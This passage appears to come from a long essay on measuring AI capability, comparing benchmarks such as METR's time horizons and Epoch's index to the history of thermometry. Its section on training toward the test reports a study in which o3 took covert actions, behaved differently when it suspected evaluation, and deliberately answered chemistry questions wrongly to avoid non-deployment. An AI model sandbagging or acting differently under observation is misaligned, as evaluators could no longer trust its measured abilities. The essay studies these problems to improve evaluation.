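They checked whether benchmarks for the same concept agree with each other and whether benchmarks for different concepts agree less. The second check matters because if a test of reasoning and a test of knowledge agreed perfectly, they might be measuring one ability rather than two.

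The capability benchmarks met the first requirement but mostly failed the second. Reasoning benchmarks ranked models in similar orders, but they often agreed just as well with knowledge benchmarks as with each other. Summarisation was the only exception. Many safety benchmarks failed even the first requirement. Correlations were often close to zero or negative within each of the groups for bias, refusal and detecting unsafe content.

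BBQ is a widely used benchmark meant to measure bias, but one result suggests that this label is wrong. Its accuracy score agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

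The format of a benchmark also affected its results. Desai and colleagues divided benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal into multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers graded by a language model. A shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they grouped the formats only by whether a language model did the grading, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. Gmelin's observers in Siberia could agree because they all used mercury, and benchmarks graded by a language model may similarly agree because they share a grading method.

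Desai and colleagues also found a possible failure of comparability. They compared their rankings of three models with those of HELM, an earlier Stanford project, on 14 shared benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten of these, but only 0.25 on the other four, where free-form answers had to match a key. HELM had shown the models worked examples first and Desai's team had not, which probably explains the difference. Three models are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that even the order of models can depend on how testers ask the question.

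The method can detect a real difference between concepts. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on over-refusal tests, which check whether a model also refuses harmless ones. Two abilities predicted individual answers on these benchmarks clearly better than one, but for reasoning and knowledge, one did almost as well as two.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the common factor in benchmark scores largely reflects the size of the models, meaning the number of adjustable values they contain. Agreement between capability benchmarks therefore may not show that they all respond to a single general ability, as mercury, air and alcohol all respond to temperature. To distinguish size from ability, as with total heat and temperature, researchers need cases in which one varies without the other, such as models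 of the same size that developers trained in different ways.

Kearns instead builds size into the statistical model as a separate influence on ability. The resulting estimates predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the calculation more accurately than an existing method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. This suggests that benchmarks measure something besides size.

Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of a dominant general factor, so their results cannot rule out smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge. They also warn that weak agreement does not prove that safety benchmarks are bad, because a concept such as bias may have several aspects that need not correlate. Their main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

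### Extending the time horizon

METR's tasks give unreliable time horizons above 16 hours, much as a mercury thermometer is useless above mercury's boiling point. The history of pyrometers suggests two conditions for extending the scale.

A new method should agree with the old one wherever both work. If METR builds a set of week-long tasks, it should also use the same method to build some tasks that take one to 16 hours, and check that models get the same horizons on these as on the existing suite. The overlap has to be wide, unlike Wedgwood's, which covered only four degrees of his clay scale.

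But comparing methods where they overlap cannot reveal an error that begins above the overlap. For long tasks, METR would also need at least two methods that rely on different assumptions. It could keep paying people to do the tasks. Rein said timing the main set for the original paper cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly a few hundred thousand. Getting three successful attempts at each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours would require 3,600 hours of work, and far more if half the attempts failed. All the attempts in the original study took 2,529 hours.

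Rein also mentioned taking tasks from work that people had already done. Company records might supply times for projects that would be too expensive to repeat. The staff who did the work would have known the project well, so their times would make a task look short, whereas times from newly hired contractors make it look long. Because the two methods tend to err in opposite directions, similar horizons from both would be good evidence that the estimates are about right. A third estimate could come from the rate at which a system makes fatal mistakes on shorter tasks, as in Rein's model. This estimate would not depend on human times for long tasks, but it assumes that mistakes are no more common late in a long project than early in it.

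Two ways of scoring attempts in which a model cheats bracket its time horizon in the same way. Counting them all as failures makes the horizon too short if the model could have completed some of those tasks honestly, and counting them all as successes makes it too long if the model could not have completed them all. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the resulting range of 11 to over 270 hours is too wide to be useful. Any longer tasks that METR adds to its suite must meet the same conditions of overlap and independent support before anyone can treat horizons measured on them as a continuation of the old scale.

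A scale based on the human population has a different limit. With B = 10 and about eight billion people, the highest level is 9.9, for a task that only one living person can do. Tasks that nobody can do have no level, however much harder they may be.

### A straight line or an exponential

METR's and Epoch's scales tend to put models in the same order but space them very differently. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points on the Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If C is a model's score on the index and a model with score C₀ has a horizon of h₀, then

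h = h₀ × 2^((C − C₀)/5).

The table applies this to five invented models, with a horizon of 5 minutes for the weakest.

| Capabilities Index | 80% horizon | Gain on the index | Gain in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 5 minutes | – | – |
| 135 | 10 minutes | 5 points | 5 minutes |
| 140 | 20 minutes | 5 points | 10 minutes |
| 145 | 40 minutes | 5 points | 20 minutes |
| 150 | 80 minutes | 5 points | 40 minutes |

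If a company released one of these models each year, the index would rise steadily while the horizon grew faster and faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. If the 80% horizon grew that fast, the index would rise by about 17 points every year under Naam's rule.

Either scale can look strange when applied to real models. METR's estimates were about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. In hours, that one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computer to Opus 4.5. It was also only about 1.3 doublings, which Naam's rule would convert to 6 points.

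The relation follows from the formulas. In METR's, the chance of success depends on log h − log t, and in Epoch's it depends on C − D. The logarithm of the horizon does the same job in one formula as capability does in the other. With natural logarithms, METR's formula can also take the form

P(success) = h^α / (h^α + t^α),

which contains no logarithm outside the exponent's definition and compares h with t directly. Both forms give exactly the same probability for every model and every task. No record of successes and failures, however long, can therefore show whether h or log h is the better measure of ability. If testers also give up the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, the scores establish little more than the order of the models.

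Physicists faced the same choice between Thomson's two absolute scales, one of which was the logarithm of the other. They chose the one that made the laws of heat simplest and agreed best with existing thermometers. For AI, the arguments so far concern what people want the number for. An employer who pays by the hour may reasonably care about hours. On the other side, Rein said that METR takes the geometric mean of people's times because it thinks the times vary by factors, with some people taking many times as long as others. If a small increase in difficulty multiplies the time people need, doublings are a more natural unit of ability than hours.

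Romero and colleagues call their scales ratio scales, but these scales also depend on this choice. With B = 10, one person in 100 can do a task at level 2, and one person in 10,000 can do a task at level 4. They could equally well have numbered the tasks 100 and 10,000. The harder task would then be 100 times as demanding instead of twice as demanding, even though the human results were the same.

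### Improving a scale or changing the subject

Weidinger and colleagues give car safety as another example of refining a measurement. People first blamed accidents on drivers, then asked how well cars protected their occupants in a crash, and in Europe later included the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. This was a good reason to change the ratings. But a car's rating can fall when pedestrians are included even if the car protects its passengers as well as people had thought, because the new rating measures something different.

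A simple test can help separate such changes from corrections. Before looking at the new readings, people revising a scale should be able to identify a fault in the old scale and estimate how much it affected each reading. The new readings should then differ from the old ones by about that much. If readings also change where nobody had found a fault, by more than chance would explain, the revision has at least partly changed what the scale measures. Joule and Thomson's work on the air thermometer passes, because they calculated its error at each temperature from the cooling of air in the porous plug. METR's correction of March 2026 also passes, because METR had found a mistake in its curve fitting and could recalculate the horizons from the same test results.

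METR's revision of January 2026 is a harder case. It repaired or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes, all faults that someone can identify without knowing any model's horizon. METR had left the new long tasks out of the original study and added them after they passed its quality checks. They came from the same collection as many of the old tasks. So far the revision looks like correction combined with enrichment.

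But a model that struggles with ten-minute tasks will fail nearly all tasks of eight hours or more, so adding more of these long tasks should have little effect on its horizon. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 still fell by more than half. Repairs to short tasks, a different mixture of short tasks, or chance might explain the drop.

An analyst could investigate why the estimates changed, because METR keeps both the old and new ones and publishes its data and code. The revision left 102 of the original 170 tasks unchanged. The analyst could calculate the horizons from those tasks alone, then add the repaired tasks, and then the new ones. Any shift after adding the repaired tasks would count as correction, because it would come from faults that METR had identified. If the horizons of weak models shifted mainly after adding the new tasks, that would mean the new suite contains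 a different mixture of work.

METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty, which implies that the revision both repaired faulty tasks and changed the mixture of tasks. *METR Time Horizons* treats faster progress as the most important news in the revision. METR now estimates a shorter doubling time for the period since 2023, which raises growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year, although none of the models had changed. To the extent that the difference comes from repairing faulty tasks, METR had underestimated the rate of progress on its original scale, but to the extent that it comes from the new mixture, the two rates describe progress at different kinds of work.

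## Where the comparison between temperature and AI capability fails

Changing the mix of tasks can reverse the ranking of two models as well as alter their apparent rate of progress. Daniel Filan gives the example of one model that is better at programming in Python and another that is better at translating Latin. Which is more capable depends on how much weight each task is given.

Suppose model A solves 90% of Python problems and translates 50% of Latin passages correctly, while model B scores 70% and 80%. If Python makes up a share w of the test and Latin the rest, A scores (50 + 40w)% and B scores (80 − 10w)%.

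| Python's share of the test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 78% |
| 50% | 70% | 75% |
| 60% | 74% | 74% |
| 80% | 82% | 72% |

A software company and a classics department could run this test honestly, get opposite results, and each be right about which model it needs.

Finding out which of two bodies is hotter requires no such choice. When they touch, heat flows from the hotter to the colder, whether they are copper, water or air. The flow stops when they reach thermal equilibrium, where neither warms the other. Two bodies that are each in equilibrium with a third are also in equilibrium with each other. If a thermometer stands at the same mark in two baths, no heat will flow between the baths when someone connects them.

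For AI models, the closest equivalent to putting two bodies in thermal contact is a contest between two models. If each player has a strength, and the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two strengths, then doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against every opponent. *General capability*, Gregory Lewis's essay of 4 August 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts this as a true ratio scale, but only of the odds of winning. Somebody still has to choose the game, and in some games A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, which never happens with temperatures.

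The mixture matters less when models are far apart in ability. If A did better than B at both Python and Latin, no choice of w could put B ahead. Recent models are better than those of a few years ago at almost everything, so people can rank them without agreeing on a mixture. The mixture matters most for models of similar strength, such as those rival companies release within weeks of each other.

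The word "heat" was once ambiguous in a similar way. People made progress by separating temperature from the amount of heat rather than by agreeing on how much weight to give each. Perhaps "capability" needs dividing too, as Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried to do with their 18 scales.

This is a good reply, but the division has to follow real differences. Melting ice absorbs heat while its temperature stays the same, so anyone can watch one quantity change without the other. The attributes people want to measure in AI are harder to separate. Perrier describes them as partly overlapping at best, and Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for reasoning and knowledge mostly rank models in the same order. Each of the 18 scales also still depends on which questions are chosen.

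### The model and the product

Filan also finds it unclear whether testers should measure a model alone or together with the software around it. The two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 showed how much that software can affect a score. In practice, testers could measure more than these two things. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, distinguishes a model's answers to a benchmark, the output of a product built on the model, the work after a person has reviewed it, and the consequences of using that work.

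Test results for an AI model may be weak evidence about a product built on it, even when both go by the same name. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text, and another study finds that lawyers catch 90% of the errors in draft memos. A law firm might multiply the two error rates and expect 1% of its memos to reach clients with a mistake. But the firm's product has to find the relevant text itself, and its mistakes may be harder to spot than those in the study, so both studies could be sound and still not support the 1% figure.

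Reynolds cites a real case in which companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented information) because the tools retrieved documents before answering. Magesh and colleagues (2025) later found hallucinations in the tools' answers to more than 17% of queries.

Thermometer makers also had to decide what they were measuring, and the Royal Society's committee settled this by specifying where to put the bulb. AI testers can likewise decide to test the finished product with its users instead of inferring its performance from that of the model. But they have to test each product separately, because AI has no equivalent of thermal equilibrium that would let them apply one product's result to another.

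### Training towards the test

Fahrenheit's record of the boiling point of water gave no one a reason to change how water boils, but AI developers train their models to do better at the skills that benchmarks test.

*How to game the METR plot* shows that a model's measured time horizon could depend on a few tasks. In 2025 the best models had time horizons between one and four hours, and METR's suite contained only 14 tasks of that length. The tasks' topics were public, and most of the tasks came from cybersecurity contests or machine learning. A developer could have bought or generated similar problems and trained a model on them. Two more successes would raise a model's score on those 14 tasks from 50% to 64%.

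The essay argues that companies were already working on these skills for their own reasons, so METR was measuring what developers were trying hardest to improve. It does not claim that any company trained for METR's chart. Training decisions could also lower a result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, but on none that take two to four hours. The essay suggests that this was because most of the few tasks in the longer group were cybersecurity contests, which Anthropic may have avoided in training. If so, Anthropic's caution about cybersecurity shortened the model's measured horizon for software work in general. This is a guess, and with so few tasks, chance is also a plausible explanation.

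A test result can be accurate even if the model was trained for the test. A runner who trains for the 100 metres does get faster over that distance. Similarly, a model that trains on many software problems and then solves new ones has become better at software. But that does not show it has improved equally at work it was not trained for. Testers can check this with tasks from other fields. Keeping the questions secret is not enough, because developers can still train on the same kinds of problem.

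A model can also change its behaviour because it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made models more aware of this, and more common when they made them less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to situations that don't look like tests.

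In one example, o3 found information suggesting that it might not be deployed if it did too well on chemistry questions, and it deliberately answered some of them wrongly. A low score can therefore mean either that a model cannot do the work or that something in the test gave it a reason not to.

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to separate these explanations. It calls something a capability if success varies with the demands of a task, and a propensity if behaviour varies with the incentives. Testers could keep the chemistry questions the same and change only what the model reads about the consequences of a high score. If the score changes, the original test was not measuring chemistry alone. If the score stays the same, that is some evidence that the test measured only chemistry, although a model may treat both versions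 as tests.

### Did progress accelerate in 2024?

Regnault compared thermometers containing fluids that nobody had developed to distinguish between his baths. But researchers develop benchmarks to distinguish between current AI models, because a test that every model passes or fails is of little use. Lewis argues that two AI scales may therefore share an error that makes them seem to confirm each other independently.

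The two scales, Epoch's index and METR's time horizon, both show faster progress from 2024. Epoch AI reports that before April 2024 the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year, and afterwards by about 15. METR's trend sped up by 40% in October 2024. Many people took this agreement as confirmation that AI itself had begun to improve faster.

Lewis's alternative starts from the kinds of benchmark in use. Around 2024, developers introduced reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. At about the same time, researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and other multi-step tasks. If these replaced tests that depended more on knowledge, the meaning of "general capability" shifted towards the new models' strongest skills.

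To see how this could produce an acceleration, suppose that models gain 10 points a year in reasoning and 4 in knowledge, and that neither rate changes.

- If reasoning makes up 20% of an index, the index rises by 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 points a year.
- If reasoning makes up 60%, it rises by 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 points a year.

The index now rises 46% faster, although the models are not improving any faster at either skill.

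Epoch does not set such weights directly, but its formula gives each benchmark a slope, called its discrimination, which determines how sharply scores rise as models become more capable. Lewis argues that a tilt in the index towards reasoning would appear partly as higher capability in newer models and partly as higher discrimination in newer benchmarks. He found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had about 1.5 times the average discrimination of earlier ones, or about twice without Epoch's regularisation penalty.

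METR's suite has a similar join. About a quarter of its tasks are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. If a project consists of many short actions that must all succeed, it will separate models more sharply than any one action. A model that gets each action right 98% of the time will complete 36% of projects with 50 actions, while one that gets each right 99% of the time will complete 61%. Lewis finds that the models' overall scores rise more steeply from about 25%, near the point where they have mastered the short tasks.

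A result for Claude Opus 4.6 supports the idea that the two groups of tasks fit together badly. Changing the records so that the model passes every short task it had failed lowers its 50% time horizon by about a quarter, because the best-fitting curve becomes steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. Better performance should not lower the result, so the scale has a fault, whatever happened in 2024.

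Lewis does not claim to have proved his case. He had to look up some of the benchmarks' release dates himself, and his dividing line at 2024 was arbitrary. He acknowledges that the same figures would appear if newer benchmarks really were more discriminating and Epoch's calculation had correctly accounted for it. Older, easier benchmarks may have low estimated slopes only because most of the tested models scored near the maximum on them.

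*How to game the METR plot* raised a related suspicion that METR's logistic curve creates the exponential trend, but this suspicion has less support. A METR employee replied in the comments with horizons calculated from straight-line fits, which also grew exponentially. The employee attributed the trend to scores rising at a roughly steady rate on tasks whose lengths were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The choice of curve therefore seems to matter less than the choice of tasks.

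Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) presents evidence of a real change. It examined four measures: Epoch's own index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a mathematics index, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of trend to the earlier results on each measure and checked how well they predicted the later ones. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four. On those three, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

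The bend in Epoch's index also has a plausible cause in reasoning models, which use more computation on each answer. Tillman (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought, thinks these models have probably sped up general progress. The dates fit only roughly, because the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, five months after the bend. But a trend line with a single bend may put the bend too early if the data contain a sudden jump.

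Epoch AI also puts recent growth at 14 points a year for the leading models and 6 for models without reasoning. If newer benchmarks exaggerated every difference, models without reasoning tested on the same benchmarks should have appeared to speed up too. The comparison is weaker evidence against a shift in the benchmarks towards reasoning tasks, because such a shift would favour reasoning models.

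WeirdML showed no acceleration. Lewis points out that it is a single benchmark with lower discrimination, so his account predicts this result. Epoch suggests that WeirdML differs from what developers have recently trained models to do, since it allows only five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which made a change hard to detect.

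Both explanations could be partly right. Epoch says that its three accelerating measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers and developers have focused their training. Models may have begun to improve faster at this kind of work but not in general. The agreement between the two scales supports the claim that progress has sped up in this kind of work, but it is weak evidence that progress has sped up in general, because both scales rely heavily on these tasks.

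### No theory of difficulty

A measure of capability, unlike a thermometer reading, has to come with a measure of how difficult tasks are. Filan sees no close counterpart to this in temperature, but other physical properties do have one. Voudouris and colleagues compare capability to fragility, which people measure by the force needed to break an object. Fragility can be measured even though it involves both the object and the force applied to it.

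The comparison works because physicists can measure force without breaking any glass. Testers can do something similar for some AI tasks. Suppose a model adds 5-digit numbers correctly 90% of the time, 10-digit numbers 50% of the time and 15-digit numbers 10% of the time. Its ability at addition is then 10 digits, regardless of other models' scores. But nobody knows how many digits of addition are as difficult as a legal argument. Voudouris and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know which features of mathematical problems make them hard for language models. They compare the task ahead to early thermometry, when people had to discover which physical quantities reliably tracked heat.

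Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends defining a capability by its expected relations to other capabilities before designing a test for it. Theories of human ability offer a starting point, and a leading one relates reasoning to working memory and processing speed. He grants that reasoning may relate differently to other capabilities in language models. Faster people, for example, tend to do somewhat better on intelligence tests, but, as Lewis notes, a company can make a model answer twice as fast by giving it more hardware, without making it more intelligent.

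Lewis is more hopeful about scaling laws, the unusually regular relations that describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall as developers train it with more computation. He sees a possible hint of something like Carnot's ideal engine in "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as extra computation.

A result for AI like Carnot's would show that performance on every kind of task depends on one quantity, however developers had built the model. Scaling laws do not establish this, because they relate compute to prediction error, and the relation between prediction error and useful work is much less clear. Lewis points out that ten times the effective compute does not mean ten times the capability. Even a law as strong as Carnot's might not settle the spacing of the scale, since Thomson based two differently spaced absolute scales on Carnot's theorem.

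Researchers can copy an AI model, reset it after every test and alter one part of it at a time. Neither psychologists nor most early physicists had this much control over what they studied. Trendler's objection that psychologists lack experimental control is therefore much weaker when applied to AI. Freiesleben adds that researchers can easily give one model a great many tests, whereas human volunteers get tired or drop out.

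This control makes some otherwise difficult experiments possible. Researchers could take two copies of a model, train one on cybersecurity contests, and test both on other subjects. The result would show how far training in one subject improves performance in others, and so how well a score on that subject indicates general capability. They could repeat this for many subjects to find out which abilities rise together and which can change separately. But they need access to the model itself, which developers often do not give. They also have to think of the right feature to vary, which they cannot learn just by repeating an experiment.

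### Agreement and time

Chang's principle of respect depends on people already sharing a standard worth respecting. People largely agreed about hot and cold before there were thermoscopes, but Lewis observes that people's impressions of AI differ much more.

A capability index and people's impressions can differ, for instance, on the size of an improvement. On an early version of Epoch's index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive. Epoch suggested that the models released in between had made GPT-5 less surprising, or that there was too little data on older models. Lewis replies that the sizes of the steps depend largely on the index's assumptions, so there was no particular reason for them to match anyone's impressions.

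Researchers have not agreed on how many abilities to measure. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three underlying factors in language models' scores, while Ilić found one. The number can depend on which models and tests researchers include.

Touch was not a precise standard either, and it could not show whether two rises in temperature were equal. In AI, too, people agree about large differences. For example, nobody thinks GPT-2 is more capable than GPT-5. This may be enough agreement to start with, but the most important disputes, such as whether progress is speeding up, are about the size of differences.

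The scientists who developed thermometry also had more time than AI researchers do. More than a century passed between Réaumur's discovery that mercury and alcohol thermometers give different readings and Regnault's tests of comparability, and experimenters could return to the same phenomena throughout. Marcet could boil water in 1842 to check what Cavendish had said about it in the 1770s. METR, by contrast, announced a new suite of tasks in January 2026 and called it nearly saturated the following month. By the time researchers have found and corrected the faults in an AI test, the models they most want to compare may already be too strong for it.

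AI experiments are much faster, which makes up for some of this. De Luc needed four weeks to prepare one sample of water, while a tester can give copies of a model hundreds of tasks at once. But slow experiments were only part of the reason thermometry took so long. Thermometry also needed theory. Earlier experimenters could have built something like Joule and Thomson's porous plug, but without Thomson's formula they could not have used the slight cooling of air passing through it to correct a thermometer.
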